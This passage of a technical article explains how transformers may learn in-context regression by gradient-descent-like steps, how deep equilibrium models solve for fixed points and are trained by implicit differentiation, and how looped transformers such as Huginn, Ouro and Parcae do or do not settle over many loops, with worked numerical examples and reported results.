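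The probe for the next vector is weak evidence, as is a logit lens reading that improves with depth. The product with the inverse matrix is more specific evidence because other methods don't have to produce it as an intermediate result. The matching loss curves also support the account, but another method that approaches least squares at the same speed would produce them too.

A mistake that the account predicts is stronger evidence for it. The researchers gave the trained transformers ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. Because copying pairs every vector with the next one, the network should also fit a mapping from y₁ to x₂, although the two are unrelated. The error rose over the first few examples before it fell, and a least-squares fit to the same pairs showed the same rise. Placing a trained separator token between the examples improved performance considerably.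 The researchers note that large language models show a similar early rise in error, though that alone doesn't establish the same cause.

### When training finds the gradient step

Theory partly explains why a single attention layer learns to take a gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for linear regression data, the best possible weights for one linear attention layer implement one gradient step. The proof does not show that training reaches those weights.

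Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed the training itself. Their sequences follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ without noise, and W is diagonal with complex entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate turns by its own fixed angle at each step. The layer starts from simple diagonal weights and divides its sum by the number of examples. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent and have mean zero, as in a normal distribution with equal variances, training converges to a layer that performs exactly one gradient step from W = 0. If every sequence starts from a vector of ones, training generally does not converge to this, and in simulations the result was closer to preconditioned gradient descent.

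Even where training finds the gradient step, the predictions can be poor. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for one coordinate is the correct value times cr², where r is the coordinate's starting size and c comes from the learned weights. The prediction is right only when r² = 1/c, but r differs between sequences. Large values of r dominate the squared error, so training chooses

c = E[r⁴] / E[r⁶].

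For a normal distribution with variance σ², this step is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). Since r² averages σ², the prediction averages only one fifth of the correct value, which Zheng and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The layer overshoots for the roughly 2.5% of coordinates that start more than 2.24σ from zero. The predictions are right if each sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because the curvature is then constant. So a fixed step can fail even when the layer corrects for prompt length and the test data resemble the training data.

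### A loop that learns the power method

Normalization removes this difficulty in at least one task. Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, trained a linear attention layer in a loop to find the leading principal component of a set of vectors. This is the eigenvector of XXᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. The classical power method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by XXᵀ, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. On the structure that training preserves, each pass through the layer computes

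a → (a + ρXXᵀa) / ‖a + ρXXᵀa‖.

The loss measured only how far the final vector was from the correct direction and included no term for the power method. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent still makes ρ grow without limit. As ρ grows, the old state a becomes negligible and each pass becomes one power step. The layer keeps its residual connection but replaces the state's direction instead of adding a small correction.

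Without normalization, ρ stays finite, even when every layer is trained to match the result of a power step. With eigenvalues 2 and 1, for example, each pass of the power method halves the unwanted component relative to the wanted one, while a layer with ρ = 0.5 reduces it only to three quarters. If the two components start out equal, after ten passes the unwanted one is 0.001 times the wanted one with the power method and 0.056 times with the layer.

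The proof extends to new sets of vectors of length 1, as long as the starting vector has some component in the correct direction. No step size is too large, because normalization discards the length of the result. However, the proof requires linear attention, specially arranged inputs and starting weights, and training data without a preferred direction.

### Rival algorithms

A network that solves a regression need not use gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues mention studies suggesting that multi-layer attention models can perform higher-order methods such as Newton's. In the example with curvature 5, a Newton-type method can approximate the inverse 1/5 by repeating

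m → m(2 − 5m).

Each step squares the relative error, whereas gradient descent at η = 0.1 halves it. Starting from m = 0.1, the predictions 30m are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, compared with 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63 for gradient descent. The first two predictions are the same for both methods, so in this example we cannot tell which one a shallow network uses. We can tell from how quickly the predictions improve over several layers, although GD++ also uses curvature and is faster than plain gradient descent. The term "gradient descent" therefore only loosely describes what the deeper networks learned.

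Another rival explanation is that transformers use induction heads, which find earlier inputs similar to the current one and copy what followed them, without fitting a model. Von Oswald and colleagues compared an idealized version of this method with least squares on their sequences. Copying got worse as the number of dimensions grew, while least squares was hardly affected. Copying also requires a sharply selective softmax, but the later layers of their transformers behaved almost linearly. This counts against copying as the main method in their tasks, where every sequence follows a linear rule, though copying is well suited to the many exact repetitions in text.

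### A layer that solves the regression

If a transformer uses many layers to approximate a least-squares solution, one layer that computes the solution directly should be able to replace them. This is the purpose of the mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper. For each token, it finds

Φ* = the Φ that minimizes ½ Σᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

and returns Φ*q. The keys kᵢ serve as inputs, the values vᵢ as answers and q as the query. The layer has no learned step size that could be wrong for a new prompt. On the linear sequences, one mesa-layer beat six layers of linear attention when both received ready-made pairs. An ordinary attention layer followed by a mesa-layer did better than a seven-layer transformer. This fits the proposed mechanism, but an exact regression solver would help on such tasks whatever the ordinary transformer was doing.

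The first mesa-layer had to process tokens one after another, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced that layer's update rule with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that works on many positions in parallel and calculates its step size from the data at every iteration. The new layer can also gradually forget old tokens. With zero solver steps, it reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

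MesaNet language models of up to a billion parameters matched transformers of the same size in average perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on sequences of the training length. They predicted early tokens better and late tokens worse. On tasks that require finding information in the prompt, the largest MesaNet scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%. MesaNet compresses earlier tokens into matrices of fixed size, while a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token. When the prompt gave 100 examples of how to unscramble words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%.

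In every layer, the regression for one or two heads became harder to solve as the text went on, because its steepest and flattest directions became more unequal, and the solver needed more steps. Cutting the number of steps everywhere hurt predictions for late tokens most. When each head could stop once its error was small enough, about 9 steps on average gave the same quality as 30 fixed steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers has no comparable way to add steps for a harder prompt.

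MesaNet shows that solving small regressions is useful for modelling language, but its optimizer is built into the architecture. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training determines only the objectives, meaning which keys and values to fit.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute that the results carry over to models trained on natural text. One of their objections is that a gradient step on all the examples sums their contributions, so the order of the examples should not matter, yet language models' answers often depend on it. This is evidence against the 2022 construction as a literal description of these models. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because in a stack of layers where tokens cannot attend to later ones, the errors stored at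 the examples can depend on their order.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test that looks inside the models. The study gave 12 open language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states (four in this study) and emit a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol well, a language model has to learn the process from the prompt and infer its current state. Across 75 versions of the task, the predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the context grew. No single known algorithm matched them in every version, but the comparison ruled out Baum–Welch, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the process.

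Dai and colleagues then trained probes on the layers of Qwen3-1.7B to read out the quantities that different algorithms would compute. To test whether the model used a quantity, they altered the layer's state just enough that the probe read out another sequence's value, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a probe could easily read out a prediction based on the last symbol alone, but altering that prediction had almost no effect on the output. Altering the prediction of a linear model of the last four symbols had a much stronger effect. In OLMo-2-1B, probes could read out the best possible estimate of the hidden state, but even replacing the layer's whole state did not change the output to match.

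This weakens the probe evidence from 2023, which showed that intermediate results were readable but not that later layers used them. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations" instead of the best iterative inference. The experiments support the finite window better than the gradient descent, because the best-matching group of algorithms includes models fitted by gradient descent and models fitted by ridge regression, which solves for the weights directly. The alterations changed the fitted model's prediction, so they don't show how the transformer obtained the weights.

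If successive layers improved those weights step by step, the weights should become easier to read out with depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, the readout error was low in the first layers, rose through the middle ones and fell again only from about layer 18 of 28. That does not look like steady descent, although a linear probe could miss weights that the middle layers store in another form. A stronger test would disturb the fitted weights in one layer and check whether the next layers correct them. The first half of a model may be a good place to try this, because later layers there did respond to a missing correction in Csordás and colleagues' skipping experiments.

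## Deep equilibrium models

The mesa-layer solves a small regression directly instead of approaching the solution over many layers. A deep equilibrium model similarly solves directly for the fixed point of a whole block.

### From a loop to an equation

Bai and colleagues began by observing that in networks that use the same weights at every layer, each successive layer changed the state less, and the state tended towards a fixed point. If only that final state matters, a solver that reaches it more directly can replace the loop through the layers.

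The transformer version of a deep equilibrium model has a single block, f(z; x). The state z contains the vectors of all the tokens in the text, and the solver starts with every entry at zero. Input injection adds a linear transformation of the original token vectors x to the queries, keys and values at every evaluation of the block. The block ends with layer normalization.

At a fixed point,

g(z) = f(z; x) − z

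equals zero, so finding it is a root-finding problem. Newton's method replaces g by its tangent at the current state and moves to the point where the tangent is zero. In many dimensions that step requires the inverse of g's Jacobian, a matrix far too large to compute here.

Broyden's method works with a running guess B of that inverse:

z → z − B g(z).

Broyden's method keeps an estimate B of the inverse Jacobian of g(z) = f(z; x) − z. After each step, it corrects B so that B turns the observed change in g into the observed change in z. The first guess is B = −I, so the first full step moves z to z + g(z) = f(z; x), the result of an ordinary pass through the block.

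The map z → −1.1z + 1 shows the benefit, because plain iteration diverges on it. At z = 0, g is 1, so the first step gives z = 1, where g is −1.1. Since g fell by 2.1 while z rose by 1, B becomes −1/2.1. The next step gives z = 1 − 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.476, which is the exact fixed point before rounding. A real block is nonlinear and has many dimensions, so the solver needs more steps. It stops when the fixed-point error falls below a tolerance or it reaches the maximum number of steps.

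### The gradient without the steps

Training has to know how the loss ℓ changes with the block's weights θ. Backpropagation through every solver step would give an answer, but it would have to store all those steps. Implicit differentiation uses the equation that the result satisfies instead:

z* = f(z*; x, θ).

A change in θ affects the right-hand side directly and also through z*. With J as the block's Jacobian at z*, differentiating both sides gives

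dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J · dz*/dθ.

Moving the last term to the left and solving for dz*/dθ gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

and the chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

The inverse exists if J has no eigenvalue equal to 1. The formula does not depend on the solver's path, so any two solvers that reach the same state give the same gradient.

As a scalar example, let f(z) = az + 1, where a is the weight to train. At a = 0.5, the fixed point z* is 2. The direct effect is ∂f/∂a = z* = 2, and (1 − J)⁻¹ = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so their product, dz*/da, is 4. Differentiating z* = 1/(1 − a) gives the same value. If the target is 3 and the loss is ½(z* − 3)², then ∂ℓ/∂z* is −1 and the gradient with respect to a is −4. A gradient step of size 0.025 raises a to 0.6 and moves the fixed point to 2.5.

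When the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + … In the example, the direct effect of 2 passes through the block again and adds 1, then 0.5, and so on up to 4. Backpropagation through infinitely many loops would give this same total. Bai and colleagues avoid computing the inverse by solving

u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z*

for the row vector u, again with Broyden's method. This requires only products of a vector with J.

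An ordinary network stores the state after every layer for backpropagation, so its memory use grows with depth. A deep equilibrium model needs only z*, x and the contents of one pass through the block, whether the solver took five steps or fifty. (Broyden's method does store two extra vectors per step while it runs.)

The 2019 experiments used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. An equilibrium transformer with 110 million weights reached a perplexity of 23.2, where lower is better. Transformer-XL, a leading design of the time, reached 23.6 with 18 separate layers and the same number of weights. The equilibrium model used 3.7 GB of memory, compared with 9.0 GB for Transformer-XL, but took 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run. In a smaller comparison, a model that applied the same layer 16 times reached 34.9, while an equilibrium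 model of the same size, which solved for the fixed point, reached 32.4.

### No fixed point, or several

The equation z = f(z; x) may not have a solution. A plain pre-norm block returns z + F(Norm(z)), so it has a fixed point only where F(Norm(z)) is zero. If no such state exists, the solver runs to its step limit and returns its latest estimate. The gradient formula then doesn't apply, because its derivation assumes that z* solves the equation.

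Normalization at the end of the block ensures that a fixed point exists. It keeps every output inside some ball, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is attracting or easy to find.

Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) found in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* that an equilibrium transformer without normalization at the end of its block diverged after about 25,000 training steps, while the original design did not. The original design still needed weight normalization, which controls the scale of the weight matrices. Without it, the solver collapsed at around 18,000 steps.

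A block can also have several fixed points, and then the output depends on the starting state and the solver. The Hopfield update q → tanh(2q) has attracting fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96, which correspond to its two stored patterns, and a repelling one at 0. A solver that starts at 0 stops there, although any small disturbance would make plain iteration move away. From 0.4, plain iteration converges to 0.96. Newton's method instead jumps to −1.84, because the slope of tanh(2q) − q is nearly zero at 0.4, and then converges to −0.96.

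### Slower solvers and growing gradients

Bai and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the solver needed more steps as training went on. In the models they reviewed in 2021, the number of steps could more than triple by the end of training. The Jacobian at the fixed point also grew. Bai and colleagues suggest that training favours "deeper" networks, in which many passes through the block contribute to the result. In the scalar map, this means that *a* is closer to 1.

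| a | Fixed point | Loops to halve the error | Exact gradient dz*/da | One-step gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 10,000 | 100 |
| −0.9 | 0.53 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| −1.1 | 0.48 | never | 0.23 | 0.48 |

As a approaches 1, convergence slows and the exact gradient grows without bound, because it contains the factor 1/(1 − a). With many dimensions, the same happens when any eigenvalue of J approaches 1. At a = −1 the loop stops converging, but the gradient stays small. The last column shows a common shortcut, which replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity and keeps only the direct effect of the weights. The hierarchical reasoning model, a small looped network for puzzles, uses this kind of gradient.

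Limiting the number of solver steps reduces computation but makes the gradient unreliable, because the solver may stop far from the fixed point. In the 2021 experiments, training with fewer than 20 evaluations of the block often diverged.

### Penalizing the Jacobian

The 2021 repair adds a penalty to the training loss:

ℓ + γ‖J‖²/d,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J, d is the number of entries in the state, and γ sets the strength. The spectral radius can never exceed ‖J‖, so a smaller norm pushes it down. Computing all the entries of J would be far too expensive. But if ε is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of εJ equals ‖J‖² on average. One random vector per training example was enough, which costs about as much as one more step of the backward solver.

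Bai and colleagues measured the effect on language modelling and image classification.

| Task | Without penalty | Stopped early, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 24.0 with 30 evaluations | 29.2 with 12 | 24.9 with 12 |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 93.6% with 17 evaluations | 89.1% with 6 | 93.1% with 6 |
| ImageNet, large model (accuracy) | 77.5% with 30 evaluations | not reported | 76.8% with 15 |

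On WikiText-103, the penalty cut training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL. It also allowed the pre-norm version, which diverged without it, to reach a perplexity of 24.5. However, an equilibrium model with the penalty made slightly worse predictions and used about 30% more training memory than one without it.

The penalty encourages convergence but cannot guarantee it, because the Frobenius norm is only a loose upper bound on the spectral radius. In 10,000 dimensions, the identity matrix has a norm of 100 but a spectral radius of 1. Pushing the norm below 1 would leave the block almost unable to respond to its state. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty only eases the growing instability, and that too strong a penalty hurts accuracy. The penalty also cannot remove steps that the task requires. If a block combines only neighbouring pixels, information needs many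 passes to cross a large image.

### Restricting the block

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, chose a stricter repair and restricted the weights so that exactly one fixed point exists. A simple case is the layer

f(z; x) = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b),

with W restricted so that, for some m above zero and every vector d,

d · Wd ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖².

Suppose there are two fixed points, and let d be the difference between them. The inputs to the ReLU then differ by Wd and its outputs by d. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so each entry satisfies dᵢ² ≤ dᵢ(Wd)ᵢ. Adding up the entries gives ‖d‖² ≤ d · Wd. This is consistent with the restriction only if d is zero, so the two fixed points are the same.

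The restriction is weaker than contraction. In one dimension it allows any weight below 1, including −5. The map z → ReLU(−5z + 1) has a single fixed point at 1/6, but plain iteration from zero alternates between 0 and 1 forever. These networks therefore need solvers designed for monotone problems.

The proof depends on the simple form of the layer. In attention, the state also determines the weights of the average, so no single matrix W describes the block, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to an ordinary transformer. Bai and colleagues consider such restricted layers inflexible and hard to scale. In their comparison, a monotone network reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 24 evaluations, below the other equilibrium models. That network had only 1 million weights and the others had 10 million, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. Monotone networks also needed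 more solver steps as training progressed, just as unrestricted ones did, despite having a unique equilibrium.

### Reaching the same result from different starts

A network may not need a guarantee that covers every possible state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied path independence, which can be tested on a trained network. A network is path independent if, given enough steps, it reaches the same result from different starting states. They found that path-independent networks did better on problems harder than those in training. Performance on hard problems improved with training changes that encouraged path independence and worsened with changes that discouraged it, so the link is more than a correlation.

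One plausible reason is that a hard problem needs more steps than any training problem did, and the extra steps can take the network through unfamiliar states. An early deviation can change the answer if the result depends on the path, but the network can recover if many starting states lead to the same result.

Every contraction is path independent, and so are some networks that initially increase the distance between states. Path independence does not guarantee accuracy, because a network that ignores its input and always settles on the same state is also path independent.

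### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, keep an ordinary transformer and attach an equilibrium model to its end. The transformer, called the backbone, produces a state y₀ from which the output layer could already predict the next token. A smaller module of one or two blocks then looks for a state that satisfies

y* = f(y*; y₀).

The solver, Anderson acceleration, starts at y₀ and extrapolates from the last few states. The module also receives y₀ at every step.

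Among models with 60 million weights, a standard deep equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 42.2 with an average of 14.6 solver steps, while an Attractor Model reached 34.1 with 8.4. Both uses of y₀ helped the solver converge. With the full design, 99.7% of tokens converged, compared with 71% when the solver started from zero instead of y₀ and 12% when y₀ served only as the starting state.

During training, the backbone's proposals moved so close to the fixed point that, at 770 million weights, predicting directly from y₀ worked about as well as running the solver. This model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for a transformer with the same number of weights. But in the published settings, it has 37 blocks and the transformer has 18 of the same width. Since the solver adds so little after training, the extra depth may explain much of the gain. The equilibrium module could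 still have helped the backbone learn, but only a comparison with an equally deep transformer would show that.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also argue that equilibrium training prevents instability on its own. As an eigenvalue approaches 1, the gradient explodes, and in their view this barrier keeps the weights in the region where the loop converges. The argument has a gap, since in the scalar map a can pass from −0.9 to −1.1 without any growth in the gradient. The one-step gradient, which they used for most of their language models, also lacks the factor that explodes, so the barrier can't be what kept those models stable. The one-step gradient still worked well. Solving for the exact gradient improved perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91, and took 4.8 times the memory and 2.7 times as long per step.

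Their most striking result is on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. A version with 27 million weights and no separate backbone reportedly solved 91.4% of the test puzzles after training on only about 1,000 examples. That figure is uncertain, because Movahedi and colleagues reached only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce it. A general fault in their setup is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap, since their rerun of TRM, another small looped puzzle solver, came within about two points of its published Sudoku score.

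A model built by Movahedi and colleagues supports the case for fixed points on Sudoku. It has 7 million weights and solves 94.2% of the puzzles by looping until its state settles. It uses plain iteration with reduced steps because Anderson acceleration and Broyden's method made training harder in their early trials.

### What a fixed point saves

A model that has learned to converge can save computation even if it never calls a solver. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models with up to 1.6 billion weights and looked for places where they could use the final state instead of all the states leading up to it.

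Training can compute the gradient from the last few loops alone. In the scalar map, keeping k terms of the sum 1 + a + a² + … leaves a relative error of aᵏ. With four terms, the error is 6% at a = 0.5 but 66% at a = 0.9, so the shortcut is accurate only if the loop settles quickly. Applying the fixed-point formula from the start made training unstable, because an untrained block may have no stable fixed point. Ordinary backpropagation through the last few loops avoids this problem. It gives the exact gradient for those loops with the earlier state held fixed, and it approaches the fixed-point gradient as the states settle.

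This truncation also changed what the models learned. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in models trained with backpropagation through all five loops, but by at most 2% in those trained with backpropagation through only the last two. This is probably because the full gradient can train early loops to prepare a result that is right only at loop five, while the truncated gradient does not train them to do this.

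Text generation offers a larger saving. A looped model normally stores a separate set of each token's keys and values for every loop. If a token's state has settled, the model can use the last set for all the loops. With five loops, this cut storage to a third. Sharing the last set lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% for a 1.6-billion-weight model that had trained only with five loops. A model that had trained with varying numbers of loops scored 47.9% with the reduced storage. Sharing works only if the states have settled, so it is also a practical test of convergence.

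In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then normally runs its loops again to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues saved the final states from generation and ran the repeated blocks only once more. This halved the time for scoring and backpropagation, although generation still took most of the training time. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.7%, compared with 63.2% for the full method. Two runs with nearly identical gradients differed by just as much.

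Processing a long prompt was harder to speed up. A small network trained to predict the final state directly made this stage up to 1.79 times faster, but it lowered the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 47.9% to 32.9%. Stopping the original model after two loops took about as long as using the small network and scored 33.1%.

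## Looped transformers and when they settle

A looped transformer applies its blocks a chosen number of times and predicts from the resulting state, without using a solver to find its fixed point. If the state has settled by then, further loops change nothing, and the savings that Huang and colleagues found are available. Otherwise, the prediction depends on how many loops were run.

### From one repeated block to a repeated stack

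The Universal Transformer (2018) applied a single block repeatedly. In one version, each token could stop after a different number of loops. A small trained function gave the token a halting probability at every loop, and the token stopped once the sum of these probabilities passed a threshold. Later models repeat a stack of multiple blocks, and the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka compares several of their designs.

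Huginn, a 2025 language model with 3.5 billion weights, runs two blocks once (the prelude), loops the next four, and then runs two more once (the coda). The loop's initial state is random. For input injection, each loop joins the prelude's output to the current state, and a learned matrix maps the combined vector back to the usual number of entries. The number of loops varied at random during training, with a mean of 32, so Huginn had to produce usable states at many depths.

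ByteDance's Ouro, also from 2025, has no prelude, coda or input injection. The version with 1.4 billion weights sends the text through all 24 blocks four times. A gate is meant to choose which pass supplies the output, but Raschka notes that the released code always computes all four passes.

McLeish and colleagues added loops to already trained models, including Llama 3.2 1B. They kept some early blocks as a prelude and some late ones as a coda, then trained the model further with the blocks in between as a loop. *Parcae* (2026) presents smaller models designed for stability, with a limit on the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of the injection weights.

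*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compares four looped models that differ in most of the features that could affect stability.

| Model | Blocks before, in and after the loop | Usual loops in training | Input injection | Normalizes the running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | within every block and after each loop |
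| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | after each loop |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | no |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | no |

### What looping buys, and who uses it

Looping saves weights but not computation. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs 22 blocks twice. It stores half as many block weights as a model with 44 different blocks but, as Raschka explains, takes about as much computation, and as much memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens.

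Looping works well for tasks that repeat the same operation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that many reasoning problems, such as addition, need a lot of depth but not many weights. Looping adds steps but no weights to store more facts. Another 2025 study, which Raschka summarizes, found that looping improved performance on multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorized information nearly unchanged.

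Looping can also improve a model without increasing total computation. In a September 2026 study called SMELT, also summarized by Raschka, researchers ran the middle half of a model's blocks twice. They made the model narrower to offset the extra computation and added weights elsewhere. From fitted curves, they estimated that this model needs 6.8–18% less training computation to reach the same loss. *Parcae* reports that its models match the quality of ordinary ones up to twice their size.

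However, adding more loops is not always worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. In *Parcae*, the benefit of adding loops after training follows a saturating exponential, so each further loop brings a fixed fraction of the remaining improvement.

Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro have public weights, so anyone can check that they loop. Among the leading commercial models, the one reported to loop is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which The Information reported in September 2026 uses a looped transformer for part of its architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, treats this as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not mention looping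 in his public statement. He said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but noted about a week after the report that there was no official confirmation, and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's worry that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose loop count is low now but easy to raise later. Whether running more loops would make a model more capable depends on how its state changes beyond the trained number of loops.

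### Four models run for 128 loops

Blayney and colleagues ran the four models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After each loop, they measured how far each layer's state was from its state after the last loop. This distance always reaches zero at the last loop, so what matters is how early it becomes small. It became small within a few loops in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

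The fixed-point error alone would not have revealed this drift, because the change from one loop to the next also fell to a low level in Ouro. Steps can shrink towards zero without the state converging. For example, if the k-th loop adds 1/k to a number, the 128th step is only 0.008, but the number still grows by 0.69 between loops 64 and 128 and keeps growing without limit.

A loop of several blocks can settle even though every block in it keeps changing the state. Suppose the first block computes z/2 + 1 and the second computes z/2. Together they map z to z/4 + 1/2, which has its fixed point at 2/3. From there, the first block moves the state to 4/3, and the second moves it back to 2/3. On its own, the first block would settle at 2 and the second at 0. Blayney and colleagues prove that once a whole loop returns its state unchanged, the state after each of its blocks repeats as well. The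 three models that settled follow such a cycle, with a separate fixed point for each layer.

One step of an iterative method in this kind of network is therefore a whole loop. The sum of the blocks' corrections over a loop shrinks towards zero, even though the individual corrections do not. Attention settles along with the state, because with fixed weights a layer's attention pattern changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. The patterns did become nearly the same in successive loops. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens circled or drifted slowly instead of settling.

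### Each loop repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer

Lad and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer works in stages, with layers at different depths doing different work. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models repeat these stages within each loop, rather than spreading them over the loops so that early loops gather context and late ones prepare the prediction.

They mainly measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention. They divided the entropy of the attention weights by its largest possible value at that position, so that 0 means attention to a single token and 1 means equal attention to all tokens in view. They compared the profile of each loop, together with the prelude and coda, to that of an ordinary model. The correlation averaged 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro.

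The retrofitted model's score is the least surprising, because the model began as the ordinary Llama it resembles. Eight of its 14 blocks also run only once and enter the comparison unchanged for every loop. Ouro and Parcae are better evidence, since they learned their stages while training with loops. Parcae was compared with a version of the same size trained with a single pass.

Huginn is an exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalization, which prevents the few extremely large activations that shape attention in ordinary transformers. When they removed the source of these activations from the retrofitted Llama, its loops no longer resembled the ordinary model's stages either.

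Measurements of the state support the same picture. A simple classifier reading the state was best at picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question in the middle of a loop, while logit lens accuracy rose towards the loop's end. Ouro has no coda, so its later loops begin by converting the state back from the form suited to predicting a token. The state also improves somewhat between loops. The classifier's accuracy on Huginn's states rose sharply for about ten loops and then levelled off. But the models' predictions did not become meaningfully more certain from loop to loop, so if later loops improve the state, they don't do it by making the model more certain of one prediction.

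### A single number controls the drift

To test whether stability causes these differences, Blayney and colleagues used a description of the loop from *Parcae*:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R(xₜ, e).

Here e is the injected input, the matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention. They trained versions of a Parcae model with 140 million weights in which a single number, ρ, replaced A, so ρ is the spectral radius of the carried-over part. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16.

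With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity worsened once the model ran for more loops than in training. By loop 128, the attention stages had also changed considerably from those at loop 16. With ρ = 0.25, the state's size and the perplexity stayed steady, and the attention stages stayed as they were at loop 16.

If each loop added the same correction of length 1, the state would follow the map z → ρz + 1. At ρ = 1, its length would be 16 after 16 loops and 128 after 128, so later blocks would receive a state unlike any in training. At ρ = 0.25, the length would stay near 1.33. The two models differ in only one number, so comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing Ouro with Huginn, although the evidence comes from small models of one design.

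### Why limiting the linear part does not make the loop settle

Parcae's constraint keeps the spectral radius of A below 1. If R also stays bounded, as normalizing the blocks' inputs tends to ensure, the state cannot grow without limit. It can still fail to settle, because the Jacobian of the whole loop is A plus the derivative of R, and the constraint on A does not restrict that derivative.

Take a single number with A = 0.25 and R(x) = −2 tanh(x):

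x → 0.25x − 2 tanh(x).

The state cannot stay further from zero than 2/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 2.67. At the fixed point, 0, the slope is 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, so any small deviation grows and changes sign at each step. The state ends up alternating between about 1.4 and −1.4 forever.

The condition isn't strictly necessary either. The map x → x − ½ tanh(x) has A = 1 but still settles at zero, where its slope is 0.5. Blayney and colleagues call a spectral radius of A below 1 necessary for convergence, but this holds only when R is left out. Some of their experiments confirm that it is not sufficient. They looped stacks of 16 untrained pre-norm blocks with input injection, and with some random starting weights the state oscillated instead of reaching a fixed point.

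The author of *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* studied R in a small variant of Parcae. The July 2026 version of the paper had the title *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, and a simplified calculation shows where the control comes from. If a fraction a of the state carries over and each loop adds a correction of length 1 in the same direction, the state settles at length 1/(1 − a), which is 2 at a = 0.5 and 10 at a = 0.9. Layer normalization divides by this length, so the same small disturbance has a fifth of the effect on the block at a = 0.9. If s is the block's sensitivity to its normalized input, a disturbance can grow by up to

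a + s(1 − a)

per loop. This is below 1 only if s is below 1. Normalization therefore offsets a larger carry but cannot make up for a block that is too sensitive.

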